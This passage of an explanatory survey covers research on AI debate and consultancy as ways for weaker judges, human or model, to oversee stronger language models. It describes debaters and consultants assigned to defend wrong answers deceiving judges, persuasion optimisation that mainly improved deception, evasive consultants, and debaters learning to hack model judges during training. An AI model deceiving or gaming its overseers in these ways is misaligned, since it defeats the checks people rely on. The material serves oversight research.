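
1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Only the difference between two ratings matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Here it was Anthropic's Claude 2.1 writing a single draft. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had a rating of 141, and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, had −60. The difference of 201 points gives GPT-4-Turbo a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5025)), or 0.76, so it should win about three debates in four. Equal ratings give a probability of 0.5.

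The ratings came from a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models. Some debaters wrote between 2 and 32 drafts and kept the most persuasive, some revised a draft after reading criticism of it, and some did both. Each debater met four opponents of similar strength on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The final ratings were those that best predicted the observed win rates.

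Each debater also had separate ratings for arguing the right answer and the wrong one. The rating for the right answer was generally higher, and the difference grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. This supports the 2018 proposal's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these stories and this judge.

The growing difference explains the paper's best-known result. On 400 new questions, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, its general skill helps both sides equally, so the verdict depends on how much better it argues for the right answer than for the wrong one. If its rating is 100 points higher when it argues for the right answer, the formula predicts that the judge will choose correctly 64 per cent of the time. A difference of 200 points raises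 that to 76 per cent.

Consultancy had the opposite result. Choosing more persuasive drafts helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Suppose a judge believes 90 per cent of right consultants and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and so is correct 80 per cent of the time. If better drafts raise these figures to 95 and 50 per cent, the judge's accuracy falls to 72.5 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but measured accuracy also fell. Khan and colleagues suggested that earlier training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending right answers, so choosing better drafts mostly improved their deception.

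Best-of-16 sampling applies limited optimization pressure because it only chooses among responses the model would have written anyway. Valentine considered it a reasonable approximation to a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but said that real training could apply much more pressure. The study could not show whether accuracy would keep rising under those conditions.

### Whom the debaters were persuading

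Every rating in the tournament came from a model judge, but a smaller trial with 32 questions and 519 human judgments provides evidence that people also judge more accurately when debaters are more persuasive. Khan and colleagues showed people debates in which each of two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and the GPT-3.5-Turbo version rated −60, argued against a copy of itself. People were less accurate with both than they had been with GPT-4-Turbo, rated 141. The questions differed from those in the main test, but accuracy was also lower than in all the earlier GPT-4 trials, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

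The two weaker debaters gave almost the same results with human judges, although their ratings were 139 points apart. At those ratings, model judges would side with the Claude debater in about 69 per cent of debates between the two. The gap between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo was only 62 points, but the human judges' accuracy differed between them. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models probably rank debaters differently because different things persuade them.

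The inference is reasonable but indirect. The human judges saw each of the two debaters argue only against a copy of itself. Judges could reach equally accurate verdicts with either debater even if people preferred one of them in a direct contest. To compare the rankings properly, researchers would need a tournament with human judges, which would take far more human time than this trial did.

Model judges did not fully agree with each other either. In one match, GPT-4-Turbo choosing among 32 drafts faced GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing among 8. On the same transcripts, the stronger debater won 82 per cent of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 75 per cent when Claude 2.1 judged, and 70 per cent when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. The three judges mostly produced similar rankings of the 20 debaters, but the weaker judges distinguished less sharply between good and bad arguments.

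The choice of drafts raises a further problem for the human results. In the main test, a copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked every argument for how likely it was to persuade GPT-4-Turbo. When GPT-4-Base picked the drafts instead, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy weakened. The human judges were in a similar position, because the arguments they read had been picked by a model with different preferences from theirs.

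The study did not test how people judge when the debaters are as persuasive as possible to people, which is what Irving and Askell wanted to know. Debaters selected to persuade people might have made the human judges more accurate, as happened when the selecting model matched the judge. They might also have exploited human weaknesses that GPT-4-Turbo does not share.

### Overconfidence, length and quotations

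Human judges could state a confidence of at most 95 per cent, and in debates they were right more often than their confidence implied. In static debate, judges were at least 75 per cent confident in 65 per cent of their judgments, and 94 per cent of those were correct. Overall accuracy was about 88 per cent, so the remaining judgments, all made with less than 75 per cent confidence, must have been correct about 77 per cent of the time.

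GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. The researchers measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to each answer. It sometimes changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, yet still gave its choice a probability above 98 per cent. Keeping only its confident verdicts would therefore be less useful than keeping only people's confident verdicts, especially in consultancy, where even the model's most confident verdicts were often wrong.

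Part of this contrast may come from the procedure. The human judges could not state a confidence above 95 per cent, but the model could. The human judges had also spent an hour or two on a calibration game, after an earlier scoring system had led many of them to believe that maximum confidence was always best. Michael and colleagues' human judges had been overconfident when they were almost certain, so the trained judges' underconfidence may not be typical of people who judge debates.

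Model judges also favoured longer arguments. When debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, their Elo ratings rose with length, even where the longer arguments were worse. This preference had misled the researchers early on, because debaters who revised their drafts after criticism won more often but also wrote more. Strict word limits removed the advantage. There is no matching test for human judges. In a survey of 16 of them, 56 per cent said longer arguments were easier to judge, but this does not mean they trusted those arguments more.

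The third weakness was that labels marking quotations as verified or unverified had little effect on the model judge's verdicts. Khan and colleagues altered transcripts so that one debater's genuine quotations appeared as unverified. Under the original instructions, the judge's accuracy barely changed. With more explicit instructions, accuracy fell when the honest debater's quotations were marked unverified and rose when the dishonest debater's were, as it should. The researchers did not run the same test on people, who can also ignore warnings.

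The order of the answers affected weak models most. GPT-3.5-Turbo often changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as people when both had a transcript, and more consistent than people when both had to guess without one.

By the final test, the researchers had worked around the model judge's known faults with word limits, repeated judgments and rewritten instructions. These measures make the comparison with people fairer, but the judge's 76 per cent may not carry over to a model judge that lacks them, or to debaters who find a fault nobody has noticed.

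In one experiment, GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when the debaters gave only quotations, less accurately when they added arguments, and least accurately when they argued without quotations. The arguments let dishonest debaters explain away the evidence. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with people. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they are closer to how people normally use language models. Of the human judges surveyed, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on the quotations. Some of debate's benefit in this study may therefore come from having two advisers look for evidence on opposite sides, and their arguments may add little or even reduce accuracy.

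A smaller test bears on the 2018 idea of training a model to copy human judges. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates between people. Training it to output only the right answer made it more accurate, but training it to reproduce the human judge's written reasoning as well lowered its accuracy. Khan and colleagues suspected that copying human reasoning kept the model from learning to deliberate effectively itself. The test did not measure agreement with people, so it is unclear whether the less accurate model had become a better stand-in for human judges.

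### Why people got answers wrong

Human judges chose the wrong answer 161 times in the final test, in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of consultancies. The researchers read the transcript of each mistaken judgment, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and recorded all the causes they found.

When debates failed, the honest debater was most often at fault. In 67 per cent of the failed debates it had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26 per cent it had not properly answered its opponent. The judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25 per cent. In 26 per cent, the right answer was hard to support with any quotation, for example because it depended on the story as a whole. Faulty logic by the judge contributed to only 2 per cent, and misleading intuitions to 5 per cent.

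One failed debate was about what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul says he is looking for a source of protein, and the narrator says he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's line and attributed it to Paul. The quotation appeared in green because the words were in the story. The honest debater pointed out the mistake but kept repeating the quotation about protein instead of quoting the next lines, which would have shown who was speaking. The judge complained that nothing verified the speaker and chose the wrong answer with 55 per cent confidence.

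The judge is hard to blame for that verdict, because the deciding evidence never appeared in the debate, and a judge who cannot read the story depends on the honest debater to find it. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. If so, the 88 per cent reflects the quality of 2023 debaters and is not an upper limit on human judgment.

Consultancies failed mainly for a different reason. In 74 per cent of the failures, the judge could not get the consultant to reveal the evidence against its own answer. Asking for it did not help much, because honest consultants with nothing to reveal and dishonest ones hiding something gave similar replies. In 14 per cent, the judge believed the consultant without any plausible evidence. Human judges also differed from one another more in consultancy than in debate, mainly because some were much better than others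 at resisting a consultant with the wrong answer.

### Combining several judges

Irving and Askell had asked whether people judge better as a team. Several people judged each question in the final test, so the researchers could combine their verdicts afterwards. The best methods added up the judges' stated confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. Combining up to six verdicts this way raised accuracy in debate from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent.

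That is close to what Condorcet's jury theorem would predict for independent judges. If each is right 88 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 96 per cent of the time and a majority of five almost 99 per cent. But the models produced a new debate transcript for each human judge, so an honest debater that overlooked the crucial quotation in one debate might have found it in another. Khan and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from cancelling the judges' mistakes rather than the debaters'.

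Combining verdicts also helped people in consultancy. Each judge's consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, so the combined verdicts on a question could reflect arguments for both sides, somewhat as in a debate, although no single judge had heard both cases.

GPT-4-Turbo gained less from voting. Taking the majority of several of its verdicts raised its accuracy in debate by about 4 percentage points, and more than three votes brought no further gain. In consultancy, voting lowered its accuracy very slightly. Repeated verdicts from one model tend to share errors, so voting can correct only the errors that vary between attempts.

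### The discussion on LessWrong

The researchers announced their results on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss new work. A reader whom Valentine addressed as Ryan liked the paper but thought the abstract's claim that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions" overstated the findings. He objected that debates about a hidden passage were a narrow test, and said he understood that there were negative results on other tasks.

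Valentine agreed that the test was narrow and promised to qualify the abstract. A later version of the paper limits the claim to the QuALITY comprehension task and adds that the judges lacked information but were "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. The abstract in the conference proceedings still has the broader wording.

The same reader asked what would happen if people debated and GPT-4 judged. Valentine replied that the team had tried something similar by giving their GPT-4 judge the transcripts of human debates and consultancies from Michael and colleagues' study. The model was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and it agreed with the human judges much more often in debate. Valentine gave no figures, and the paper did not include the result.

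Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison in 2018 for checking a model judge against people. Higher agreement is encouraging, but higher accuracy alone would produce some of it. Two judges who made their mistakes independently and were right 88 and 76 per cent of the time, as people and GPT-4-Turbo were in the main study's debates, would agree on 70 per cent of questions with two answers. At the consultancy accuracies of 78 and 54 per cent, they would agree on only 52 per cent. To find out whether people and models respond to arguments in the same way, researchers would need to know whether they agree more often than independent judges with the same accuracies would, and especially whether they are persuaded by the same false arguments.

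The human debaters in those transcripts had also been trying to persuade a person. Valentine expected that people who knew they faced a model would try strange adversarial tactics, and he would not have been surprised if the link between persuasiveness and accuracy then broke down. He did not think this would be strong evidence against debate, because language models at the time were much more vulnerable to such attacks than people. If he was right, a model judge could fail in a debate that a person would judge correctly, and its failure would be weak evidence about human judgment.

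### What the test left out

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Anthony Fleming repeated the study on a small scale without optimising the debaters for persuasiveness, and reported that debate could still be effective. That fits the early human trial, in which GPT-4 debaters wrote only one draft.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) raises a different objection, that experiments of this kind count defending a wrong answer as lying even if the debater believes the answer. GPT-4-Turbo chose the wrong answer on 7.5 per cent of questions even with access to the story, so some of the supposed liars may have been defending the answer they would have given anyway. The proportion is small here because the questions had clear answers, but it could be much larger on questions where the debaters themselves are unsure.

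Training on human feedback had also made the debaters inclined to concede when their answer was wrong, which made the judge's task trivial. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the instructions and choosing wrong answers that had some support in the story. They acknowledged that debate might work less well with models that are disposed to deceive. Irving and Askell's worry about debaters who lie badly therefore applies to AI debaters too.

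Before settling on hidden stories, the team had tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. With GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than simpler methods on nine of ten standard tests. With GPT-4 debating and the weaker Claude 2 judging, Claude 2 did no better on a test of general knowledge than it did alone. On graduate-level science questions, the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case. Valentine described these failures as weak evidence because the team had spent only a few weeks on the experiments and had not trained any of the models.

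Those trials used only model judges, so the human results apply only to an information gap in which a program can verify the evidence. Valentine wanted someone to repeat the debates without hidden text once stronger debaters were available, and said he would think less of debate if the new debates failed to help a GPT-4 judge. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, but without human judges.

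## The 2024 Google DeepMind study with model judges only

By mid-2024, most of the evidence on debates between language models came from one reading test, in which only the debaters could read the story. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether debate also helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters but reasons less well. They ran debates on nine tasks, and every judge was a language model.

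### Nine tasks and four judges

The researchers took 128 questions for each task from existing tests and cut each question's answer choices to two, usually the right one and a wrong one picked at random.

In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. These tasks used the QuALITY stories, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and very hard science questions from a test called GPQA, for which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the right answer. One Wikipedia question asked whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted the same sentence, which describes the common bile duct as forming where the cystic duct joins another duct. The honest debater took this as proof that the two are separate. The dishonest one argued that the cystic duct must be part of the common bile duct, and so the same thing.

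In five more tasks, the judge and debaters had the same information. The questions covered general knowledge at school and college level, the GPQA science questions without the explanations, common misconceptions, school arithmetic and formal logic. For arithmetic, the two answers were short computer programs, only one of which gave the right result. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and wants to know how many hours 120 pages will take. The ninth task used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

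Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, argued in all the main debates. The four judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge on the ninth task.

Debates had three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Each debater wrote four drafts of every argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. The debaters could reason in private before writing, but the judge normally had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

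In consultancy, the judge questioned the consultant between rounds. The researchers ran every question twice, with the consultant arguing for a different answer each time. In one session, the consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant named a program from the 1990s but no opponent, and said the records were hard to find. The judge pointed out the change of subject and asked again. The consultant evaded the question again, and the judge chose the right answer.

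### What model judges made possible

Kenton and colleagues used models instead of people to reduce cost and repeat experiments faster. The nine tasks had 1,152 questions in total, so collecting one human judgment per debate, with one debate per question, would have taken more judgments than the 953 in Khan and colleagues' final test. The study used about five million calls to language models.

Using model judges, the researchers could also partly control the capability gap between debaters and judges. They could put the same questions to four judges of different strength with the same debaters and see whether debate helped more as the gap widened. This is difficult with people, who in 2024 were better than the debaters at some parts of a task and worse at others. The judges' accuracy roughly followed their known general ability, with Gemma 7B last, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro close together,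 and Gemini 1.5 Pro first.

### Results by type of task

Debate beat consultancy on both groups of text-only tasks. Earlier studies had shown this only for the QuALITY stories. Whether debate also beat a judge working alone depended on whether the task included a text hidden from the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with judge alone, text hidden | Debate compared with judge alone, same information |
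|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the task involved a text normally hidden from the judge, every judge did best when the researchers let it read the text. Even Gemma 7B did better with the text than with a debate about it between two much stronger models. In its August 2024 summary of its safety research, Google DeepMind said this challenged expectations, because theory suggests that a debate should be about as useful as full access to the information, or more useful.

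On tasks with no hidden text, Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. They thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so there was no gap in ability to study. One of the two most informative judges gained from debate by a narrow statistical margin, and the other did not clearly gain. They summed this up as "either small or no benefit".

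The image questions add little to this because the judge and debaters were the same model. Debate did not differ significantly from the judge alone (p = 0.11). Consultancy scored lowest, but Kenton and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the difference is significant. In their main discussion, they describe consultancy as significantly worse than the other protocols, but in an appendix they exclude the image task from that claim when comparing consultancy with debate.

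Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reported that debate had always led to more accuracy in this study. That is roughly true when debate is compared with consultancy, but not when it is compared with the judge alone. In the same article, Irving said that debaters must be better than the judge in some respect, and asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In Kenton and colleagues' results, debate clearly helped when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, and much less when they were only better at reasoning.

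### Changing the set-up

The researchers next varied the set-up, but most changes made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three. Showing them six worked examples did not reliably help, and it didn't matter whether the debaters wrote at the same time or took turns. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either had no effect or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

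Two of these results are discouraging for debate. Judges gained nothing from later rounds, which are meant to let each debater expose the flaws in the other's case. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made debaters more likely to win without making the judge noticeably more accurate. Kenton and colleagues called the second result a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, because choosing among drafts is meant to imitate training with less compute.

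The order of the answers also swayed these judges, more in debate than in the other protocols. Khan and colleagues judged each debate twice to correct for this, but Kenton and colleagues found that putting the answers in random order was enough. When Khan and colleagues judged a debate only once, they always listed the right answer first, so a preference for one position could change the measured accuracy. With random order, the judge still makes these errors, but they are spread evenly between right and wrong answers.

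To test whether better debaters lead to better verdicts, the team held a tournament of opening arguments between five debaters. One was Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing among four drafts, and the other four were the study's models, which each wrote a single draft. All five had higher Elo ratings when arguing for the right answer. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters were stronger. On tasks without one, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judges' accuracy varied much, perhaps because the judges could rely on their own knowledge. The link Khan and colleagues had found between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker on these tasks.

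In the tournament, both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would predict. Kenton and colleagues speculated that a model may favour writing from its own family of models. Human judges would not have this particular bias. It could distort the tournament ratings, but it can't explain the main results, because both debaters there were copies of the same model.

### Letting the AI choose its side

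In the experiments so far, the researchers had assigned the answers. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger proposed letting the consultant choose its own. He argued that this could work even with an untrustworthy AI, if it was rewarded in training for being as convincing as possible.

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and added open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for its preferred answer and the other must argue against it. For both, they reanalysed existing transcripts instead of running new sessions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept the consultancies in which the consultant had argued for Gemini's answer. For debate, they labelled the debater assigned that answer as the protagonist, so the debaters did not know which of them had that role.

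Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88 per cent of the questions with a hidden text, 84 per cent of those without one and 71 per cent of those with images. A judge who always believed an open consultant would get the same scores but miss all of the consultant's mistakes. For supervision, the judge's accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong matters more than its overall accuracy.

On those questions, judges did much better with open debate than with open consultancy. Open consultants were about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. Judges sided with the protagonist in a debate less often than with a consultant, which made them somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

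Overall accuracy can hide this difference. As an invented example, suppose an AI is right on 84 per cent of questions and a judge believes it 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right. The judge is right on 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 77 per cent of questions, but catches only one mistake in ten. Suppose that with a debate, the judge is right 80 per cent of the time when the AI is right and 45 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is slightly lower, at 74 per cent, but the judge catches more than four times as many mistakes. The study's results had a similar pattern. Overall accuracy was higher with open consultancy than with debate on questions with a hidden text. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method.

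Roger was not surprised that open consultancy did badly when the consultant was mistaken. In a discussion of the study with Kenton and colleagues, he described open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes and said it can't catch errors in those beliefs. He wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible would still argue for the answer it thought was true or learn to pick the easier answer to defend. The study couldn't test this because it trained no models. His comments also led the researchers to look for bugs. They found that they had selected the consultants' answers with the wrong model and corrected the results.

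Open consultancy is closer than the assigned version to how people use AI systems, since a chatbot normally gives the answer it judges best. Because the study used only model judges, it doesn't show whether people would be as easily convinced by a mistaken open consultant. In Khan and colleagues' study, people were far better than GPT-4-Turbo at rejecting consultants with wrong answers, but the researchers had assigned those answers. Kenton and colleagues' judges did worse against wrong answers the consultant had chosen itself than against assigned ones, probably because a question that misleads a strong model is harder than average.

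### Where the strongest judge went wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, half of them about formal logic and half about common misconceptions.

Each logic question gives a set of premises in plain English, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion follows, such as that Fae is not herbivorous. One answer is a correct chain of reasoning. The researchers made the wrong answer by reversing statements in that chain, changing "is" to "is not" or vice versa. In 11 of the 12 failed debates, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge sided with the opponent anyway. The twelfth debate failed because the honest debater argued poorly.

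The debates about misconceptions failed for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly. In two more, the judge was inattentive and let the dishonest debater steer it to only part of the question. In another, the judge made a logical error, and one debate could not be settled without outside information.

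The logic failures matter most for the comparison with people. Debate relies on the judge to recognise a flaw once a debater points it out, but the judge in these debates often missed flaws that the honest debater had pointed out. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so a lack of general ability does not explain the failures well. One difference is that the debaters could reason before they wrote, while the judge by default could not.

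There are reasons to think many people would have avoided these errors. All the premises are in the question, and a person could check a disputed step on paper once the debater had identified it. Khan and colleagues' human judges seldom made logical errors, but the debates they judged were about stories, which rarely require a long chain of deductions. But people are prone to belief bias, so they might reject a valid conclusion about an imaginary cat because it conflicts with what they know about real cats. The study includes no human verdicts on these debates, so it can't show whether the errors are specific to language models or whether human judges would make them too.

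### The researchers' own reservations

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate despite its poor showing against the judge alone. They suggested that the comparison may favour the judge alone because developers usually train and test language models on answering questions directly, and judging a debate is less familiar. They also suggested training judges on debates and running studies with human judges for comparison.

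In its August 2024 summary, Google DeepMind put the point more strongly, saying its impression was that the debaters' arguments were "quite good" and that the models were "not very good at judging debates". If this is right, the weak results on questions without a hidden text were partly due to the model judges, and people might have gained more from the same arguments. The team was already training its model judges to be better proxies for human ones. It used model judges mainly to speed up research, and expected people to judge when developers used debate to align a real system. It would want much more validation before giving that role to a model.

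The researchers also listed limits unrelated to the choice of judge. They had only instructed models to debate, not trained them to win. Earlier training in honesty may also have made the debaters worse at defending wrong answers, a problem Khan and colleagues had encountered too.

The researchers wrote that the study was "limited by not using humans" and by using AI that was far from superhuman in many respects. They said a key uncertainty was whether people will be able to "appropriately follow and accurately judge arguments made by superhuman AI". Using human judges would have addressed only part of this uncertainty, because no available debater was superhuman, but it would have shown whether people could follow Gemini 1.5 Pro's arguments.

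Nearly two years later, the team had not published its follow-up work. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, reported that the team was putting most of its effort on this kind of oversight into debate experiments. They also described a study in which people checked facts in AI output with an AI's help. Evidence gathered by the AI helped a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make people trust it too much and become less accurate. These people were not judging debates, so the result shows only that extra explanation from an AI can sometimes make a human judge less accurate.

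### Later tests with model judges

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared many more judges, using 13 language models as both debaters and judges. The debates had a format based on Kenton and colleagues' and used 20 questions from each of four tests. Engels, Baek and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. They compared both with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots, which they used as a rough measure of general ability.

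On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were neither easier nor harder to judge. The pattern was similar for the QuALITY stories and the logic questions. On the Wikipedia questions, the capability of the judge or debaters made little difference. Engels and colleagues found these results promising, since they suggest that a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters. They are less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate.

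They then used the ratings to estimate how often a chain of supervision would succeed, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of two steps that each succeed 70 per cent of the time succeeds 49 per cent of the time. For a total gap of 400 Arena points, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for three other oversight games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites the debate figure as the highest among the protocols tested.

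The ranking is weak evidence about debate's merits, because a judge who guesses is right half the time in a debate, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this. The 51.7 per cent figure is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It is also an extrapolation, since the models they tested were at most 274 points apart. People have no obvious place on this scale. A person may reason better than a highly rated model but know far fewer facts, so the trend among models can't predict how well a human judge would do.

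Charlie George tested the idea that model judges simply need practice. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (George, 2024) used copies of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, as debaters. The questions covered subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history, and there was no hidden text. George trained two weaker judges on 500 debates with the correct answers. For comparison, he trained blind judges like Radhakrishnan's on the same questions, then tested all the judges on 1,000 other questions.

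| Judge | Trained without debates | Trained with debates | Trained with debates, debaters choosing from four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.3% | 79.8% |

Both judges gained about six percentage points from the better debates. A blind GPT-4o judge, trained in the same way, scored 79.8 per cent, so GPT-4o mini with a debate did about as well as the stronger model alone. Without the training, GPT-3.5 never judged better with a debate than blind, whichever model was debating. Debate also did not help when George trained judges on debaters ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and he presumed that the judges had learned to ignore it.

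This supports Kenton and colleagues' suspicion that their judges lacked practice. It also shows how much a result can depend on how the model judge is prepared, since the same model can make debate look useless or useful across a capability gap. Human judges in earlier studies had also practised, but those in Khan and colleagues' study had practised on a few dozen questions at most, not 500. George suggested repeating the test with people who were not experts in the subjects.

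## Model judges as the source of reward in training

In training, the judge's verdict is the debater's reward. If the judge accepts a false argument, the debater becomes more likely to argue that way again, so the judge meets the same kind of argument more often. A judge that errs in one debate in twenty before training could err in most of them afterwards, once the debaters have learned what its mistakes have in common. When researchers use debate only to test a judge, a wrong verdict lowers the judge's score and has no other effect.

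Training also uses more verdicts than people could easily supply. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran 512 debates for every training step. Khan and colleagues' human judges gave 953 verdicts in four weeks, too few for two steps. A run of 100 steps takes 51,200 debates, and Wells and colleagues put its cost at about 250 dollars.

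The model judge in a training experiment may represent a future model judge rather than a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to supply the reward for training the next, through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They argue that no program can score most of the work people care about, and that people can't judge it quickly enough when one attempt at a task may run to millions of tokens. People would instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. In 2024, the same team had expected people to judge when developers used debate to align a real system. Under the newer plan, an experiment with a model judge can be informative even if a person would have decided differently.

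Training also changes the measure of success. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the trained model's first answer, so success ultimately depends on whether that answer is right.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to debate. Radhakrishnan had done the same a year earlier but did not find that stronger debaters made the judge clearly more accurate. The new study again used QuALITY stories that the judge could not read.

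Arnesen and colleagues used a judge close to the one Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a model that learns from human verdicts. They trained GPT-4-Turbo further on people's judgments from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They did this because, without the extra training, the model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated and it sided with consultants 72 per cent of the time, although consultants are right only half the time. The training made it more accurate and better calibrated.

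The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, then practised against itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from each of them to a verdict. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's side. For two speeches A and B, training aimed to make the model favour A with probability

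1 / (1 + e^(−7(r_A − r_B))).

If speech A leaves the judge 70 per cent confident and speech B leaves it 50 per cent confident, the target is 80 per cent. Arnesen and colleagues did this in two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches. The reward never depended on the correct answers.

On 433 test questions, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained by the same method also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36 per cent of the time before training and 50 per cent after, but its accuracy did not improve.

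To find out where the benefit of debate came from, the researchers compared it with three kinds of consultancy. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time with a single consultant. Accuracy rose to 72 per cent when the researchers averaged the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and to 75 per cent when it saw both consultants' speeches together. Accuracy reached 77 per cent with debate, in which the two sides could also respond to each other. The judge was as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing a case for each answer, and rebuttal contributed little.

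Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the debaters had learned to persuade only the judge that rewarded them, by showing the arguments to GPT-4o, which had received none of the extra training. The two judges' win rates for different versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with only 0.51 for consultants. After training, debaters also quoted nearly twice as much text from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. These results suggest that facing an opponent discourages tricks that work on only one judge. They do not show that the same arguments would persuade people, because GPT-4o and the training judge came from the same company and may share weaknesses that people lack.

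### When a critic improves the reward

Researchers can also test whether debate would make the reward more accurate without doing the training, which takes less compute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, does this using a form of debate without assigned sides. A model called the proposer solves a problem, and another copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees. Both then argue their positions, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The paper mainly compares this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

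The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The judge saw the same problem as the debaters. A follow-up post in June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge*, added competition mathematics.

They scored judges by macro-F1, a measure that penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. For right solutions,

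F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, b the number of wrong ones it accepts, and c the number of right ones it rejects. The same calculation for wrong solutions gives another F1, and macro-F1 is the average. If 60 per cent of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 60 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

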